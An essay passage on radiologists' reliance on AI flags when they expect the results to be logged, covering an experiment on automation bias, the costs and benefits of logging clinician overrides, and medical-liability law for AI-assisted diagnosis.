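Radiologists followed the AI's false alarms more often when they expected its result to be kept (p = 0.03). The difference for missed cancers was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). Bernstein and colleagues suggest that agreeing with the AI seems safer when its answer is on record and a patient's lawyers could obtain it.

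The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, as an early sign that record-keeping might affect how radiologists read. The analysis excluded one radiologist who had seen through the cover story. Five readers and eight false alarms gave 40 readings per condition, so a difference of 5.5 percentage points is about two readings. The participants all came from one site, knew they were in a study, and knew that no one could sue them. The researchers expect a larger effect in practice, which is plausible but untested.

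False alarms raised unnecessary follow-up by 29 points when the radiologists expected the AI's results to be deleted, and by 35 points when they expected them to be kept. Deleting the results would thus remove only a small part of automation bias, and it would destroy evidence that an injured patient might need.

### Whether hospitals should log every override

Logging clinicians' overrides gives a radiologist who has been dismissing AI flags without looking properly a reason to look. It also gives one who has looked and correctly found nothing a reason to order another test anyway, a practice known as defensive medicine.

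Where disease is rare, the second effect can cause many unnecessary recalls. Suppose that worry about the log leads the careful radiologist in the screening example to accept every true flag but reject only half of the false ones, instead of 90%. The programme then finds about 5 more cancers and recalls about 400 more healthy women. The radiologist may still prefer this, because a missed cancer seems much more likely to end in court than an unnecessary recall.

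There are still good reasons to keep a log. After a patient is harmed, it can show whether the AI flagged the problem and whether the clinician saw the flag. It can help the clinician too, because a time-stamped first reading is evidence of care, and the mock jurors seem to have given credit for that. A hospital also needs to know which flags its staff reject so that it can tell the manufacturer if the software produces too many false alarms. Taylor Wessing lists some logging among the coming requirements for high-risk systems in Europe.

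However, logging only overrides would be a mistake. If rejecting a flag requires a typed reason and accepting one takes a click, clinicians will learn that agreeing is quicker and attracts less attention. The hospital would also collect evidence of under-reliance but not over-reliance, because the log would not record when a doctor followed a wrong output.

It makes more sense to record the AI output, whether the clinician opened it, and the final decision in every case. The hospital could then count harmful agreements as well as harmful overrides, and show a court how often the flags were false. This wouldn't remove the fear of being sued, since a lawyer could still pick out the one override that went wrong, but the log would no longer single out disagreement as something to explain.

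New legislation might reduce clinicians' fear of liability. Bettelheim reports that in November 2026 the American Medical Association called for federal and state laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients, and that it wants developers to disclose performance data. Disclosure would make it easier to give juries an error rate. The shield might not help a doctor who overrode a correct output, because the product worked.

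If a research log stores the AI's output even when clinicians leave it off, the log could show in a lawsuit that the AI had detected a cancer the doctor missed, even though the doctor never saw the result. Researchers should settle who can obtain these records before the study starts, and they should tell the clinicians. Otherwise, some clinicians may keep the AI on to protect themselves, and the study will no longer measure how they use it when they can choose freely.
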